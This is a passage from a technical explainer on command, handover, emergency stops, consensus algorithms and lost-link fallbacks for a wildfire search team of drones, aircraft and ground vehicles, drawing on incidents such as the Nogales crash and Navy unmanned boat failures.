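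At Nogales, the order to close the valve could have passed all four checks on commands. It came from a genuine console that had just received control, it was fresh, and shutting down an engine in flight is sometimes right, for instance if it is on fire. The failure was in the exchange of data that OSP-12 places before the transfer. That data includes the position of every control, which the gaining controller needs, but nobody compared the two consoles.

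Engineers proposed an interlock that would block the transfer while the levers did not match. The NTSB could not judge it because the agency and the manufacturer had not released the details. An interlock is probably a stronger safeguard than a checklist, since it works even when the pilot is in a hurry. It would need an exception for failed consoles, though, because a frozen console cannot take part in the handover as OSP-12 assumes. The guide recognises that a technical fault may make an orderly transfer impossible and that another operator may then have to take control. At Nogales, the interlock could have shown the pilot which lever to move. But if it had also required confirmation from the frozen console, it would have blocked the transfer even after the pilot corrected the lever, leaving the aircraft without a pilot.

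The NTSB's *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007) lists 22 recommendations, including finding the cause of the freezes, improving warnings for urgent faults, and keeping a backup pilot or an equally safe substitute readily available.

### Handover between different makers' systems

The consoles at Nogales came from one manufacturer and stood in the same room, but a search team may have to move control between stations from different manufacturers. STANAG 4586, a NATO standard for unmanned aircraft, is meant to make this possible. It defines the messages that pass between a control station and an aircraft, and a software module translates them into the aircraft's own commands. The aircraft's manufacturer would generally supply the module.

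The standard has five levels of interoperability. At the lowest level, a unit receives another unit's sensor data indirectly, and at the highest it controls the whole flight, including launch and recovery. At a level in between, a unit might control only the camera. The commander could therefore let a neighbouring fire service point A1's camera while Operator 1 continues to fly the vehicle.

The standard also specifies how to synchronise clocks to within about ten milliseconds. While this works, allowing one second for clock error in a lease is generous, but clocks drift once they lose their reference. Two clocks that drift apart by 50 millionths of a second every second will differ by one second in less than six hours.

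A shared message format does not make a handover safe. The third edition of the standard warns that compliance alone does not achieve full interoperability, because the standard covers neither the operators' proficiency nor the procedures for working together. It also does not require identical displays, so two compliant stations could exchange every message correctly while an operator misreads an unfamiliar screen, which is close to what happened at Nogales. The US guide calls for common controls and displays for similar functions, such as manual override and ending a mission.

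NATO (2017) is a later edition of the standard, with the same aim of sharing aircraft and their data. It still covers only aircraft, so it does not apply to the search team's four ground vehicles. The US guide mentions a broader architecture for unmanned systems from SAE International, an engineering standards body. If the team uses different standards for its aircraft and ground vehicles, it needs one record covering both that shows who controls each vehicle.

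### Who may stop a vehicle?

Under the rule of one controller, G2 would reject an order to stop from a volunteer beside it, even if the vehicle were rolling towards a child, because its controller is its own software. The towboat captain in California had the same problem. Designers can avoid this by separating the right to stop a vehicle from the right to direct it.

Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* describes a software stop for Spot that works independently of the lease. The team registers one or more devices, and the motors can have power only while every device keeps checking in and none is signalling a stop. Any device can cut the power immediately or have the robot try to sit down first. At each check-in the robot issues a new number, which the device must return with every bit flipped. A correct reply shows that the device is live and has received the latest number, but anyone could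 compute it, so the device's identity must be checked separately.

The settings matter as much as the mechanism. Boston Dynamics allows one type of device a time limit of up to 65,530 seconds (about 18 hours), so a volunteer's stop button could be broken all day before the robot lost power. Newer versions of the software also allow the robot to run without the stop service.

When a local safety operator and a remote commander disagree about whether a vehicle should move, a sensible rule is that a local stop takes effect at once and the commander cannot cancel it simply by sending another order. The local operator can see whether anyone is in danger, and an unnecessary stop usually causes only a delay. The US Department of Defense likewise puts people's safety ahead of saving the vehicle. It also recommends keeping the abort function separate from any AI software, and perhaps giving it a separate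 command path, so that one fault cannot disable both.

The local operator should be allowed only to stop a vehicle. G2 would have two controllers again if the volunteer could also drive it. For D3 in flight, "stop" should mean holding position or landing, not cutting the power.

The rule is hardest to apply when the local operator has left. Suppose the volunteer stops G2 and walks away, and the fire then approaches. The stop should not expire by itself, because someone may still be working underneath the vehicle. The commander needs a way to lift it deliberately, after contacting the volunteer or checking the camera. This leaves final authority with the human commander, but the team could lose G2 because of the delay.

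### When nobody can reach the commander

Control can pass between operators because a commander is there to authorise it. The US guide suggests that a team may need a hierarchy of control. Each team has to decide its own order of succession, preferably before launch and with a copy loaded on every vehicle. Otherwise the vehicles would reject the new commander's orders as unauthorised.

The search commander might name Operator 2 as first successor and Operator 3 as second, because spare attention matters more here than seniority. Operator 2 would have to land A2 or hand it over before taking command, but the team would lose only one of its two views of the fire's edge. If Operator 3 took command, six drones would need a new supervisor.

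Command can also run on a lease. Suppose the commander renews a five-minute lease by pressing a button at 15:00, then drives behind a ridge. At 15:05 the commander's tablet shows that the lease has expired, and one second later Operator 2 takes command. Telling the old commander is as important as appointing the new one, because the old commander may still be in radio contact with G1 to G4 on the far side of the ridge. Without the expiry, the team would then have two commanders giving different orders. Renewal should require a human action, because automatic renewal would continue even if the commander collapsed.

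Five minutes is a long time if G3 needs approval to leave a burning sector. A shorter lease would reduce the wait but interrupt the commander more often. Alternatively, the deputy could receive limited powers as soon as contact is lost, such as stopping vehicles and approving moves away from danger, and the rest when the lease expires. Two people could then briefly have authority over the same vehicle, so the team must decide beforehand whose order prevails. Following the deputy's order to stop or retreat is probably safer.

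When the commander reappears, Operator 2 should stay in command until the commander confirms that they understand the current situation. Operator 2 may have moved two vehicles and closed a track in the meantime, and the commander needs to hear about this before taking over. The steps for handing over a drone also work here.

If the vehicles cannot reach anyone on the list, they follow their fallbacks. They may also elect a coordinator from among themselves, but it would hold only control, and any human on the list could take that back on regaining contact.

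## Should command sit in one place or be spread across the vehicles?

Electing a coordinator is one way to spread decisions across a team. A human stays in command in every arrangement below. The arrangements differ in where the team makes control decisions, such as which drone searches which strip of forest, and in how orders and reports travel. In a central structure, one command post makes these decisions for every vehicle. In a hierarchical structure, the post directs a few leader vehicles and each leader directs a group. In a decentralised structure, vehicles make decisions with their neighbours. A switchable structure changes from one of these to another during the mission.

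| Structure | Command post fails | Relay or leader vehicle fails | Another vehicle fails | How well a human can see and stop the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | Nobody gets new orders | Vehicles beyond the relay lose contact | The post reassigns its task | Best: one picture and one order |
| Hierarchical | Leaders can still direct their groups | That leader's followers have no direction | Its leader reassigns its task | Good, but a stop order has to pass through the leaders |
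| Decentralised | Vehicles keep coordinating | Messages take another route, if there is one | Neighbours share out its task | Worst: no single place has the whole picture |
| Switchable | Depends on whether vehicles can switch without the post | The team promotes a new leader or finds a new route | As in the present structure | Varies, and the human must know which structure is in use |

Sadik, Bolder and Subasic (2023), in *A self-adaptive system of systems architecture to enable its ad-hoc scalability*, simulated a control centre that switches between central, hierarchical and "holonic" patterns. The holonic pattern adds direct links between vehicles, so another vehicle can replace a failed one. The simulation covered 20 minutes, with at most five aircraft and three ground vehicles. All the ground vehicles were out of the centre's direct range.

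Twelve minutes in, the operator switched to the central pattern. The centre kept its three aircraft but lost control of two ground vehicles, because the aircraft no longer relayed messages to them. Later, a switch from the hierarchical to the holonic pattern with the same eight vehicles raised traffic at the control centre from 6,400 to 16,000 kilobits. Extra links use radio capacity and battery power, which already limits real teams. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* reports that some Ukrainian analysts expect mature swarms of tens of drones to take another two or three years, largely because networks that link every drone to its neighbours are hard to scale.

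Sadik and colleagues argue that the holonic pattern has practically no single point of failure. Their simulation does not test this, because neither a leader nor the control centre fails in any of the nine test cases. The control centre also chooses the pattern, so a team that lost the centre might be unable to switch patterns when switching would help most.

A team therefore needs a way to switch without an order from the post. Every vehicle could use the same trigger, such as 30 seconds without a message from the post, and signal to its neighbours which structure it is using. Otherwise D1 might wait for Operator 3 while D2 and D3 divide the forest between them.

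### The argument for one command post

Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich (2026), of the German Aerospace Center, make the fullest recent argument for central command in *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms*. They compare it with decentralised and hybrid structures. In their hybrid, a central post makes the mission-level decisions and the vehicles handle low-level behaviour. They favour a central post with a standby that takes over automatically and a network that offers several routes for each message. They argue that the post can plan for the whole team and that investigators can later establish who decided what.

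The comparison is based on published literature, with no new experiment or simulation, and its ratings do not fully support its conclusion. According to the abstract, central structures with these additions "outperform alternatives across all metrics". In the table of ratings, however, they score only "medium" for fault tolerance and communication robustness, even with the additions, while both rivals score "high". Central command clearly leads on predictability and on how easily humans fit in.

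The hybrid matches or beats central command on the other four measures, so the choice depends on how much those two matter. The hybrid's "low" rating for human involvement seems harsh, since a fully decentralised team gets the same rating. The search team's drones are already a hybrid, because they avoid trees by themselves while Operator 3 approves each new search area. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich also recommend giving vehicles local autonomy within broad orders to remedy the weaknesses of central command, which makes their improved central structure hard to distinguish from a hybrid.

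A standby command post is still worth adding if it shares little with the main one. By the earlier calculation for shared causes, adding one cuts the chance of having no post from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 900. A second computer on the same generator and radio mast would reduce that chance much less.

If the link between the main and backup posts fails while the main post is still working, automatic takeover can leave both posts directing the same vehicles. Remedies include time-limited authority and a majority vote.

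### Choosing a leader by majority

Raft, which Ongaro and Ousterhout (2014), in *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm*, designed for groups of computers that must keep identical records, includes a method for electing a leader. In the search team it would work like this:

1. The leader sends a regular signal to show that it is still working.
2. If D1 hears no signal for a set time, it becomes a candidate. It starts a new numbered term, votes for itself and asks the other vehicles for their votes.
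3. Each vehicle votes only once in a term.
4. If D1 gets votes from more than half the team, it becomes leader for that term.

Under the rule in *The Raft Consensus Algorithm* (2016), a vehicle rejects messages from an earlier term, so an old leader that comes back into range cannot resume control.

A leader needs votes from more than half of the 12 vehicles, which means at least seven. If each vehicle votes once per term, two leaders can't be elected in the same term because they would need 14 votes. If a ridge splits the team, with A1, A2, D1, D2, D3, G1 and G2 on one side and D4, D5, D6, G3 and G4 on the other, only the group of seven can elect a leader.

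The five must keep counting the majority out of 12, even if the other seven seem to be gone. If they counted it out of five, three votes could elect a second leader, and the two leaders could send D3 and D4 to the same height over the same ridge.

The old leader may be among the five and unaware of the election. Stanford University's *The Raft Consensus Algorithm*, a set of lecture notes, describes a safeguard in which computers carry out an instruction only after it has been copied to a majority of the group. An old leader with four followers can never reach seven copies, so its new instructions are not carried out. Even a sound leader has to wait for copies to reach seven vehicles, a delay that is acceptable for assigning search areas but not for avoiding a tree.

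Majority rule also leaves less margin than the size of the team suggests. If D2 lands with a flat battery, the group of seven falls to six and can neither elect a new leader nor approve new instructions. If the ridge had split the team six and six, neither side could have elected a leader. If the command post could vote as a thirteenth member, the six vehicles in contact with it would have seven votes, which is still a majority of 13. This would not help if the post had failed.

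The five vehicles therefore need orders that the whole team agreed on before launch. For example, they might have to finish their present search areas, stay below 80 metres and take over no other vehicle's task. The leader of the seven has to keep its own vehicles out of that airspace even if the five have been silent for an hour, because they may still be flying. How each vehicle should respond when it cannot finish its task is a separate design problem, but the two groups' orders must be safe when carried out together.

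The vote determines only which vehicle coordinates the others. A human commander on the same side of the ridge as the five vehicles can still direct them, because human authority does not depend on how many vehicles are in range.

### When a member sends false data

Raft copes with vehicles that stop working, but only if the others follow its rules. A vehicle with a damaged computer or compromised software may keep sending plausible but false messages, and may even send different ones to different neighbours. Engineers call this a Byzantine fault, after *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, in which Lamport, Shostak and Pease described generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors.

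"The Byzantine Generals Problem" shows that three members cannot reliably agree on an order if even one of them is faulty. Suppose drone D1 has to give D2 and D3 the same order. D1 tells D2 to climb, but D3 reports that D1 told it to descend. Either D1 sent conflicting orders or D3 is misreporting, and D2 cannot tell which. D2 has to obey D1 and climb, since D1 may be sound. If D1 did send conflicting orders, D3 has to descend for the same reason, and the two sound drones do opposite things. With a fourth drone, D2, D3 and D4 can compare the orders they received and follow the majority.

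In general, withstanding f faulty members takes at least 3f + 1 members in all. One way to see why is to consider how many replies a vehicle can wait for in a team of n. Since f members may never reply, it has to act on n − f replies. As many as f of those may be false, because the silent members may be sound ones with bad radios. The remaining n − 2f true replies have to outnumber the false ones:

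n − 2f > f, so n > 3f

The 12 vehicles can therefore withstand three faulty members, since withstanding four would require 13 vehicles. After the split, the group of seven can withstand two and the group of five only one.

Lamport and colleagues also prove that unforgeable signatures remove this limit, because D3 could not then invent an order from D1. But their proof assumes that members can detect a missing message. In hilly forest, a vehicle cannot tell a late message from one that was never sent, so the minimum is 3f + 1 even with signatures.

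Agreement of this kind can also take a lot of radio traffic. With their original algorithm for unsigned messages, sending one order to a team of 12 takes 121 messages to withstand one faulty member and 9,031 to withstand three. Castro and Liskov's *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* describes a much faster method that works on networks with unpredictable delays. *Hierarchical Federated Graph Attention Networks for Scalable and Resilient UAV Collision Avoidance* (2025) proposes using Byzantine agreement only for decisions that affect a whole swarm and are not urgent, with a target time of 30 to 50 milliseconds. Nearby drones would handle anything more urgent among themselves. This division also seems right for the search team, which could vote on a new shared map and leave each swerve to the vehicles nearby.

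All 12 vehicles can agree on what G4 reported about a track even when G4 is wrong, so they still need an independent check of the report.

### Discarding extreme values

Some decisions concern a quantity, and the vehicles need only settle on a reasonable common value. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, developed an algorithm for this called W-MSR (Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced). It needs no leader, and a vehicle does not have to know which of its neighbours are faulty. The designer chooses F, the number of faulty vehicles to withstand. At each step, every vehicle does the following:

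1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. Among the values higher than its own, it discards the F highest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
3. Among the values lower than its own, it discards the F lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
4. It takes a weighted average of its own value and those that remain.

Suppose the drones need to agree on the height of the bottom of the smoke layer so they can fly below it. D1 estimates 100 metres. The others report 96, 98, 103, 105 and, from a faulty D5, 400. A plain average is about 150 metres, which would put all six drones in the smoke. With F set to 1, D1 discards 400 and 96 and averages the remaining four values to get 101.5 metres.

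Whether the whole team reaches agreement depends on who can hear whom. LeBlanc and colleagues express this as a property called (r, s)-robustness. A network is (r, s)-robust if at least one of these statements is true for every pair of non-empty groups, S1 and S2, that have no member in common:

- Every member of S1 has at least r neighbours outside S1.
- Every member of S2 has at least r neighbours outside S2.
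- S1 and S2 together contain at least s members that each have at least r neighbours outside their own group.

When a fixed network has at most F faulty vehicles, and each of them sends the same value to all its neighbours, W-MSR brings the non-faulty vehicles to agreement from any starting values if and only if the network is (F + 1, F + 1)-robust. Tekriwal, Tachna-Fram and colleagues (2022) checked the proof by computer in *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks* and corrected some imprecise wording in the theorem.

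A network with many links can still fail to reach agreement. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with two groups of four, in which each member hears everyone in its own group and two members of the other. If F is 2 and the groups start with different values, every member discards both values from the other group, so the groups never agree, even though no member is faulty. Setting F higher to be safe can therefore prevent agreement.

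Lee and Panagou (2025), in *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness*, note that a team of n can withstand at most ⌈n/2⌉ − 1 such faulty members (half of n, rounded up, minus one), or five in a team of 12. LeBlanc and colleagues prove a rule that would require each vehicle to hear at least ten of the other 11 to reach that limit, so the team would need at least 60 of the 66 possible two-way links. The team can withstand one faulty member with only 30 links. It can start with three vehicles that all hear one another and add the other nine in turn, linking each to three already in the network.

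Checking robustness is slow in large teams because the definition covers every pair of groups. A team of 12 has 261,625 pairs, which a laptop can check quickly, but the number roughly triples with each added vehicle. *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (2025) offers an easier test based on how many neighbours each sound robot has. A network that passes is guaranteed to reach agreement, although some networks that fail would also reach it.

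Moving vehicles also gain and lose links. The network can temporarily lose robustness, as long as it always regains it within a fixed number of steps. LeBlanc and colleagues simulated 14 members, one of them malicious, and removed about half the links in nine of every ten steps. The other 13 members still agreed, but more slowly.

W-MSR has limits that matter for a search team:

- **Conflicting reports:** The limit of five assumes that a faulty vehicle sends everyone the same value. If it can send different values to different neighbours, a fully linked team of 12 can withstand only three, the same number as in classical agreement.
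- **Influence within the range:** A faulty vehicle can still pull the result anywhere between the lowest and highest values that the sound vehicles started with. D5 could not move the smoke estimate to 400 metres, but it could move it to 105.
- **Choices that have no middle:** If one safe route passes north of the fire and another passes south, the average of the two goes through the fire.
- **Shared causes:** If smoke biases all six drones' sensors in the same way, the correct reading is the extreme one, and the algorithm discards it.

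The algorithm may also discard an order. If the drones have settled on a height of 80 metres and the commander enters 120 as one more value to average, they will treat it as an outlier. *Maintaining Strong r-Robustness in Reconfigurable Multi-Robot Networks using Control Barrier Functions* (2024) uses a version in which followers adopt a leader's value despite faulty neighbours, but it requires a stronger network condition. For the search team, keeping human orders out of the averaging is simpler. The drones can average their estimates of the smoke and obey a signed order about their height.

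### Trials and simulations of larger teams

*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) summarises two programmes run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, that put parts of these structures into the field. In CODE, one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, instead of the usual one or more operators per aircraft. Some trials took place without communications or satellite positioning. They show that aircraft can continue a task together without a working link, but a commander cannot stop aircraft that messages cannot reach.

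OFFSET planned for teams of up to 250 air and ground robots. In its field studies, one person supervised 100 robots of mixed types, although the workload repeatedly crossed the overload threshold. This is the best evidence here that one person can direct a large mixed team by giving orders to groups instead of individual vehicles, but it is weaker evidence that the person could have understood and corrected many failures at once.

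GURU is a hierarchical system from the US company MSBAI. Grosvenor and colleagues have tested its control of aircraft teams only in simulation. A planning layer chooses a course of action and assigns roles, an action layer turns these into short movements, and a navigation layer carries them out and reports any deviation. Under explicit rules, the system rejects a plan if too few aircraft are active or in contact, and imposes a fallback if no permitted plan remains. Each aircraft runs its own copy of the control software and uses only what it senses and the messages it receives, so the system combines central direction with decentralised execution.

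The simulator can handle teams of 200 aircraft. In one set of 256 new scenarios, training raised the share of aircraft reaching their objective from 15% to 61%. At least half the aircraft arrived in 48% of scenarios, up from none. In a separate comparison of two training stages, success rose from 56% to 70%, but the share of scenarios with a collision also rose, from 2.1% to 3.9%. The rules determined which plans were permitted but did not enforce a minimum distance between aircraft. Distance was only one of the factors the movement planner weighed. Grosvenor and colleagues acknowledge this and propose making separation a hard limit with an independent check.

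These results show that the training worked, but they compare stages of one design, so they do not show that a hierarchy is better than the alternatives. They also do not measure whether a supervisor could notice a problem and stop the team.

### Both arguments on the wildfire search

Tekriwal and colleagues give the usual argument for decentralisation, which is that a team that decides collectively has no single point of failure. If the radio at the search team's command post fails, the drones can still divide up the remaining forest and warn one another about smoke, provided they are able and authorised to coordinate among themselves.

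But removing the central command post doesn't remove other shared causes of failure, such as a common map or identical software. Links between vehicles can also spread a mistake. The Straits Times describes a Russian drone that takes its place in a sequence by watching the drone ahead. If it loses sight of that drone, it may move up too early, and the drones behind may follow.

The main objection to spreading command across the vehicles is that it weakens oversight. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich argue that an operator can hardly supervise a decentralised team in real time, and that approving its individual decisions becomes virtually impossible. The operator can still set limits beforehand and review the team's actions afterwards.

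Suppose a crewed helicopter has to cross the valley in two minutes to pick up an injured hiker, and the commander needs all eight of the search team's aircraft below 40 metres or on the ground. With central command, the commander sends one order and the screen lists each aircraft's reply. If D5 does not reply, the commander can see that at once, along with the drone's last known position.

In a fully decentralised team, the order spreads from neighbour to neighbour, so there may be no single place that holds all the replies. Stopping only part of the team may not work as intended either. If the commander orders D1 to D3 to land, D4 to D6 may treat them as lost and fly into the valley to finish the work they left.

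Most of this weakness comes from how a team handles orders, and a designer can reduce it without giving up local coordination. Every vehicle should obey a signed stop order from the commander immediately and pass it on, without a vote. Each vehicle should also include in its replies a list of the others it has heard from, so that the commander can build a complete picture from a few working links. This adds some radio traffic, but much less than reaching agreement on every movement would.

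The command structure can also differ between vehicles. *Survey on Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Networks* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) rates the ground station's role in communication as high when a human is in the loop, medium when a human is on the loop and low when the aircraft is autonomous. A1 and A2 have to stay under central control because people are flying them. The drones can coordinate their search patterns within areas Operator 3 has approved, and the ground vehicles can warn one another about blocked tracks.

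On this evidence, the search team should have one human commander, a standby post with separate power and radio, and vehicles that coordinate locally within approved limits. If both posts fail, a majority of the vehicles can elect a coordinator, which cannot widen those limits. This arrangement is somewhat less efficient because the coordinator might find a better search area that it cannot assign. It also cannot guarantee that the valley is clear for the helicopter. If seven aircraft confirm that they are down and D5 does not report, the helicopter has to wait or take another route, unless the commander knows from the orders loaded before launch where D5 will be.

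## What should vehicles do when they lose contact or cannot go on?

After D5 loses its link, the commander can know where it will be only if it behaves predictably. CFI Notebook's *Lost Link*, a study page for pilots, recommends that an aircraft's lost-link plan include at least a route, points to circle, altitudes, communications procedures and places to end the flight deliberately if nobody can recover the aircraft. A plan that works for one vehicle can fail for 12, so the designer has to write the vehicles' plans together.

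### From a missed heartbeat to a fallback

A typical lost-link routine has five steps:

1. The control station sends the vehicle a heartbeat, a short message showing that the link works, about once a second.
2. The vehicle measures the time since the last heartbeat. When this passes a limit, called the timeout, it treats the link as lost.
3. It waits in a harmless way, for example by hovering, in case the link returns by itself.
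4. It tries to reconnect, perhaps through a second radio or a neighbouring vehicle, or by climbing above a ridge.
5. If that fails, it carries out its fallback, which may be to continue, return, land, anchor or stop.

The timeout depends on how much the vehicle needs the link. ArduPilot's *Rover Failsafes*, part of the manual for a widely used open-source autopilot, gives a default of five seconds for ground vehicles. In that time, G1 would drive 10 metres at 2 metres per second, while A1 would fly 125 metres at 25 metres per second, possibly in a turn that Operator 1 had meant to end. The manual for PX4, another open-source autopilot, recommends a short timeout for manual control because the vehicle keeps following the last command until the timeout expires.

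A short timeout also produces more false alarms. The vehicle can detect that it has lost contact but not why, and ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe* lists ordinary causes such as a loose wire or an operator switching off the ground station. When ArduPilot's developers considered a five-second rule for drones, Mackay (2014), in *Copter GCS failsafe*, worried that it would cause unexpected returns and landings. The waiting step avoids much of this problem because a vehicle can start hovering after a second or two, which is easy to undo, and leave a return or landing until later. ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function* describes a short failsafe followed by a long one, and PX4's *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)* describes a vehicle holding position while it waits for manual control to recover.

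Heartbeats need to travel both ways. If D4 can send but not receive, it will look healthy on Operator 3's screen while it prepares to return home. Each heartbeat should include the number of the last one received from the other side, so that both sides can detect a failure in either direction.

If 12 vehicles all try to reconnect every second, they may overload a link that has just recovered. MarineLink's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters report, describes US Navy tests in April 2025 in which the Starlink satellite network had trouble carrying the data needed to control several boats and aircraft. Each vehicle should wait a random few seconds before trying to reconnect, wait longer after each failure, and send its position and faults before any video.

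A vehicle that has begun a fallback should not end it automatically when the link returns. Otherwise, a link that came and went behind a ridge could send D4 back and forth between its search area and its landing site. ArduPilot's aircraft stay in the failsafe's flight mode until someone changes the mode.

Disabling the link-loss routine can leave an aircraft with little battery for the flight home. *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*, from drone maker DeltaQuad's manual, explains that with the trigger disabled, an aircraft that loses its link while holding position stays there until its battery runs low, and only then starts for home. ArduPilot's failsafe for ground vehicles also stays inactive if no ground station has ever connected, whatever the settings, so a team should test the routine on every vehicle before launch.

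### How the sequence changes with the level of autonomy

The timings below are assumptions for the search team, to show how the sequences differ.

| Step | A1, A2 (remotely piloted) | D1–D6 (supervised) | G1–G4 (autonomous) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 1 second | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
| While waiting | Autopilot levels the aircraft and circles | Hover at the assigned height | Drive on to the next wide part of the track |
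| Reconnecting | 30 seconds, by backup radio | 60 seconds, through neighbouring drones | 5 minutes, trying again on high ground |
| Fallback | Fly home by an assigned route | Finish the approved strip if power allows, then land at an assigned site | Drive to an approved clearing and park off the track |

A1 changes most when it loses contact, because its autopilot takes over the steering. The autopilot should do as little as possible, so it should circle at a known height rather than finish mapping the fire.

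Many autopilots allow drones to keep flying their patterns after losing contact. ArduPilot has a setting to ignore the loss of the ground station during an automatic mission, and PX4 by default ignores the loss of manual control during one. This is sensible if nobody was using the joystick, but it prolongs the drones' unauthorised move from autonomy level 6 to level 7. A time limit of, say, five minutes keeps that move brief.

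The ground vehicles lose little control but a great deal of news. G3 can choose its own route, but it no longer learns where the fire is. If the fire can advance at 20 metres a minute, G3 should stay further from its last known edge as its map ages:

safe distance = fixed margin + speed of fire × age of map

With a fixed margin of 100 metres and a map 20 minutes old, the distance is 100 + 20 × 20 = 500 metres. When no route to the next hut keeps that distance, G3 should stop working and go to its clearing, even if its cameras show a clear track ahead.

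### Which permissions should lapse with the link?

Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Unmanned systems vulnerable to the enemy* suggests that a vehicle without communications may have to continue with much more limited functions. Which functions to limit depends on why each was permitted. If a function was permitted because a human could watch or intervene, that permission should end soon after the human can do neither.

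| Permission | What it relied on | After the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| D4 may swerve around trees | D4's own sensors | It remains |
| D4 may fly its approved strip | Operator 3 being able to stop it | It lapses after five minutes |
| D4 may descend to look at a person | Operator 3 watching the camera | It lapses at once, and D4 climbs back to its assigned height |
| D4 may move to a new search area | Operator 3's approval of each move | D4 may not start a move |
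| G3 may leave its sector for work | The commander's approval | G3 may not leave for work |
| G3 may leave its sector to escape fire | The commander's approval before launch | It begins, on listed tracks only |

The last row lets G3 leave a burning sector when nobody can approve its departure. This permission applies only while the link is down and G3's sensors or its ageing map show that the fire is too close, and it ends when G3 reaches a clearing. Because the software is doing something that normally needs a human, the commander has to approve the tracks beforehand. The designer also has to check that G3 and G4 cannot meet head-on along any of them.

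The link may also fail after D4 has started a move that Operator 3 approved. D4 should usually finish the move, because Operator 3 considered the whole route and stopping halfway could leave D4 at a height reserved for A1. Similarly, ArduPilot has a setting that lets a drone continue a landing it has already begun.

### Eight aircraft and one landing pad

Returning home is a sensible fallback for each of the eight aircraft. Suppose the radio fails and they all reach the only landing pad at the same moment, each with enough battery or fuel for ten more minutes. A1 and A2 can land vertically, as the drones do. Each aircraft occupies the pad for 90 seconds and counts as landed at the end of that time.

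The aircraft land one at a time, 1.5 minutes apart, so the kth lands after 1.5k minutes. The sixth lands after 9 minutes, but the seventh needs 10.5 and the eighth needs 12, so both run out of power in the air. Each had arrived with more than six times the reserve it would have needed to land alone.

PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* describes a function that sends an aircraft home when its remaining flight time falls to the time needed to return, including the climb, descent and landing, plus a safety margin. The calculation does not account for other aircraft waiting for the pad, so the team has to include time for the queue in the margin.

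The simplest remedy is a larger reserve. For n aircraft that each need the pad for s minutes, every aircraft needs:

reserve ≥ n × s = 8 × 1.5 = 12 minutes

One aborted landing adds another 1.5 minutes, bringing the total to 13.5. Every flight loses the extra 3.5 minutes, because the aircraft must start home earlier even when the radio works. A fixed landing order reduces the average time needed to 6.75 minutes, since the first aircraft needs only 1.5 minutes and the eighth needs 12. However, this plan has little slack if the first aircraft is late.

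Separate landing sites shorten the queue. With two pads and four aircraft at each, the last one lands after 6 minutes, so the original reserve is enough with 4 minutes to spare. The pads have to be far enough apart that the same smoke is unlikely to close both.

Staggered returns also help. If the aircraft arrive a minutes apart, the eighth arrives 7a minutes after the first, so its time in the queue and landing must satisfy:

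12 − 7a ≤ 10, so a ≥ 2/7 of a minute, or about 17 seconds

Gaps of 18 seconds would therefore be just enough to save the last aircraft, and gaps of 90 seconds would remove the queue. But an aircraft uses as much power waiting over the forest as over the pad, so a delay that starts when the link fails keeps the aircraft apart without saving energy. Staggering saves the last two only if they have more power left than the others, perhaps because the team launched them later, or if they can wait on the ground.

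Two pads are probably the best first step because they need no coordination in the air. The team can add a larger reserve for aborted landings and a fixed order to keep the aircraft from descending together.

Other fallbacks clash in less obvious ways. G1 may stop on a narrow track that G2 needs to reach its clearing. D2 may hover at 60 metres while D3 climbs through that height on its way home. When several failsafes trigger in one vehicle, PX4 takes the most severe action, but that rule cannot resolve a clash between two vehicles. A 2018 US military safety briefing, published by the defence industry association NDIA, lists both loss of communications and unsafe returns to base as hazards.

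Checking the vehicles two at a time would find the blocked track and the crossing heights. If each vehicle has four fallbacks, the team's 66 pairs give 1,056 combinations, which a computer can check quickly. Pairwise checks would miss the conflict at the landing pad, though, because any six aircraft can share the pad safely. The designer also has to test what happens when every vehicle needs the same place at once.

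### When is it unsafe to stop?

In self-driving car design, a "minimal risk condition" is the state a vehicle should reach when it cannot complete its trip, usually a stable stop. The risk is minimal only compared with the vehicle's other options and may still be higher than anyone would accept, so a minimal risk condition is not always a safe state.

An idle boat can keep moving with the current. In August 2025, a worldwide Starlink outage left about two dozen unmanned US Navy boats bobbing off California for almost an hour. MarineLink mentions no collision or damage. In a current of half a metre per second, a boat that neither anchors nor uses its engine drifts 1.8 kilometres in an hour. That may be harmless in open water but dangerous near rocks or a shipping lane. A stopped boat is also an obstacle to boats that are still moving, as in the July 2025 test collision that Reuters reported.

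Navy officials recognised Starlink as a single point of failure. A second network could serve as a backup, but it needs a trial with every vehicle using it, because the Navy's report on the April tests also found problems with the radios and with another company's network system. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Reuters that Starlink's advantages outweigh the risk of an outage. He may be right, but a fleet that relies on Starlink can still have a better fallback than drifting.

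A vehicle can also become stuck while its link works. In May 2025, the Navy was trying to launch 30 unmanned boats that used Lattice, autonomy software from the US company Anduril. According to a Wall Street Journal account excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, which made them a hazard to other vessels. Personnel were still towing them to shore at 9 a.m. the next day. In a follow-up report, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was corrected and checked immediately. The Navy said the exercise was handled safely.

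Anduril replied that critics had taken a few setbacks out of context. In Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, the company acknowledges that several boats needed a tow because of a software fault, and says engineers fixed it before testing resumed. It argues that large integration trials are the right place to find such faults. This is a reasonable defence of testing, but it does not address the sailors' complaint about safety during the test.

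A lost-link timer would not have helped those boats if heartbeats were still arriving. They needed another way to accept a few simple orders, such as "move clear slowly", from a controller separate from the faulty software. Towing was the only way left to clear them, and it took all night.

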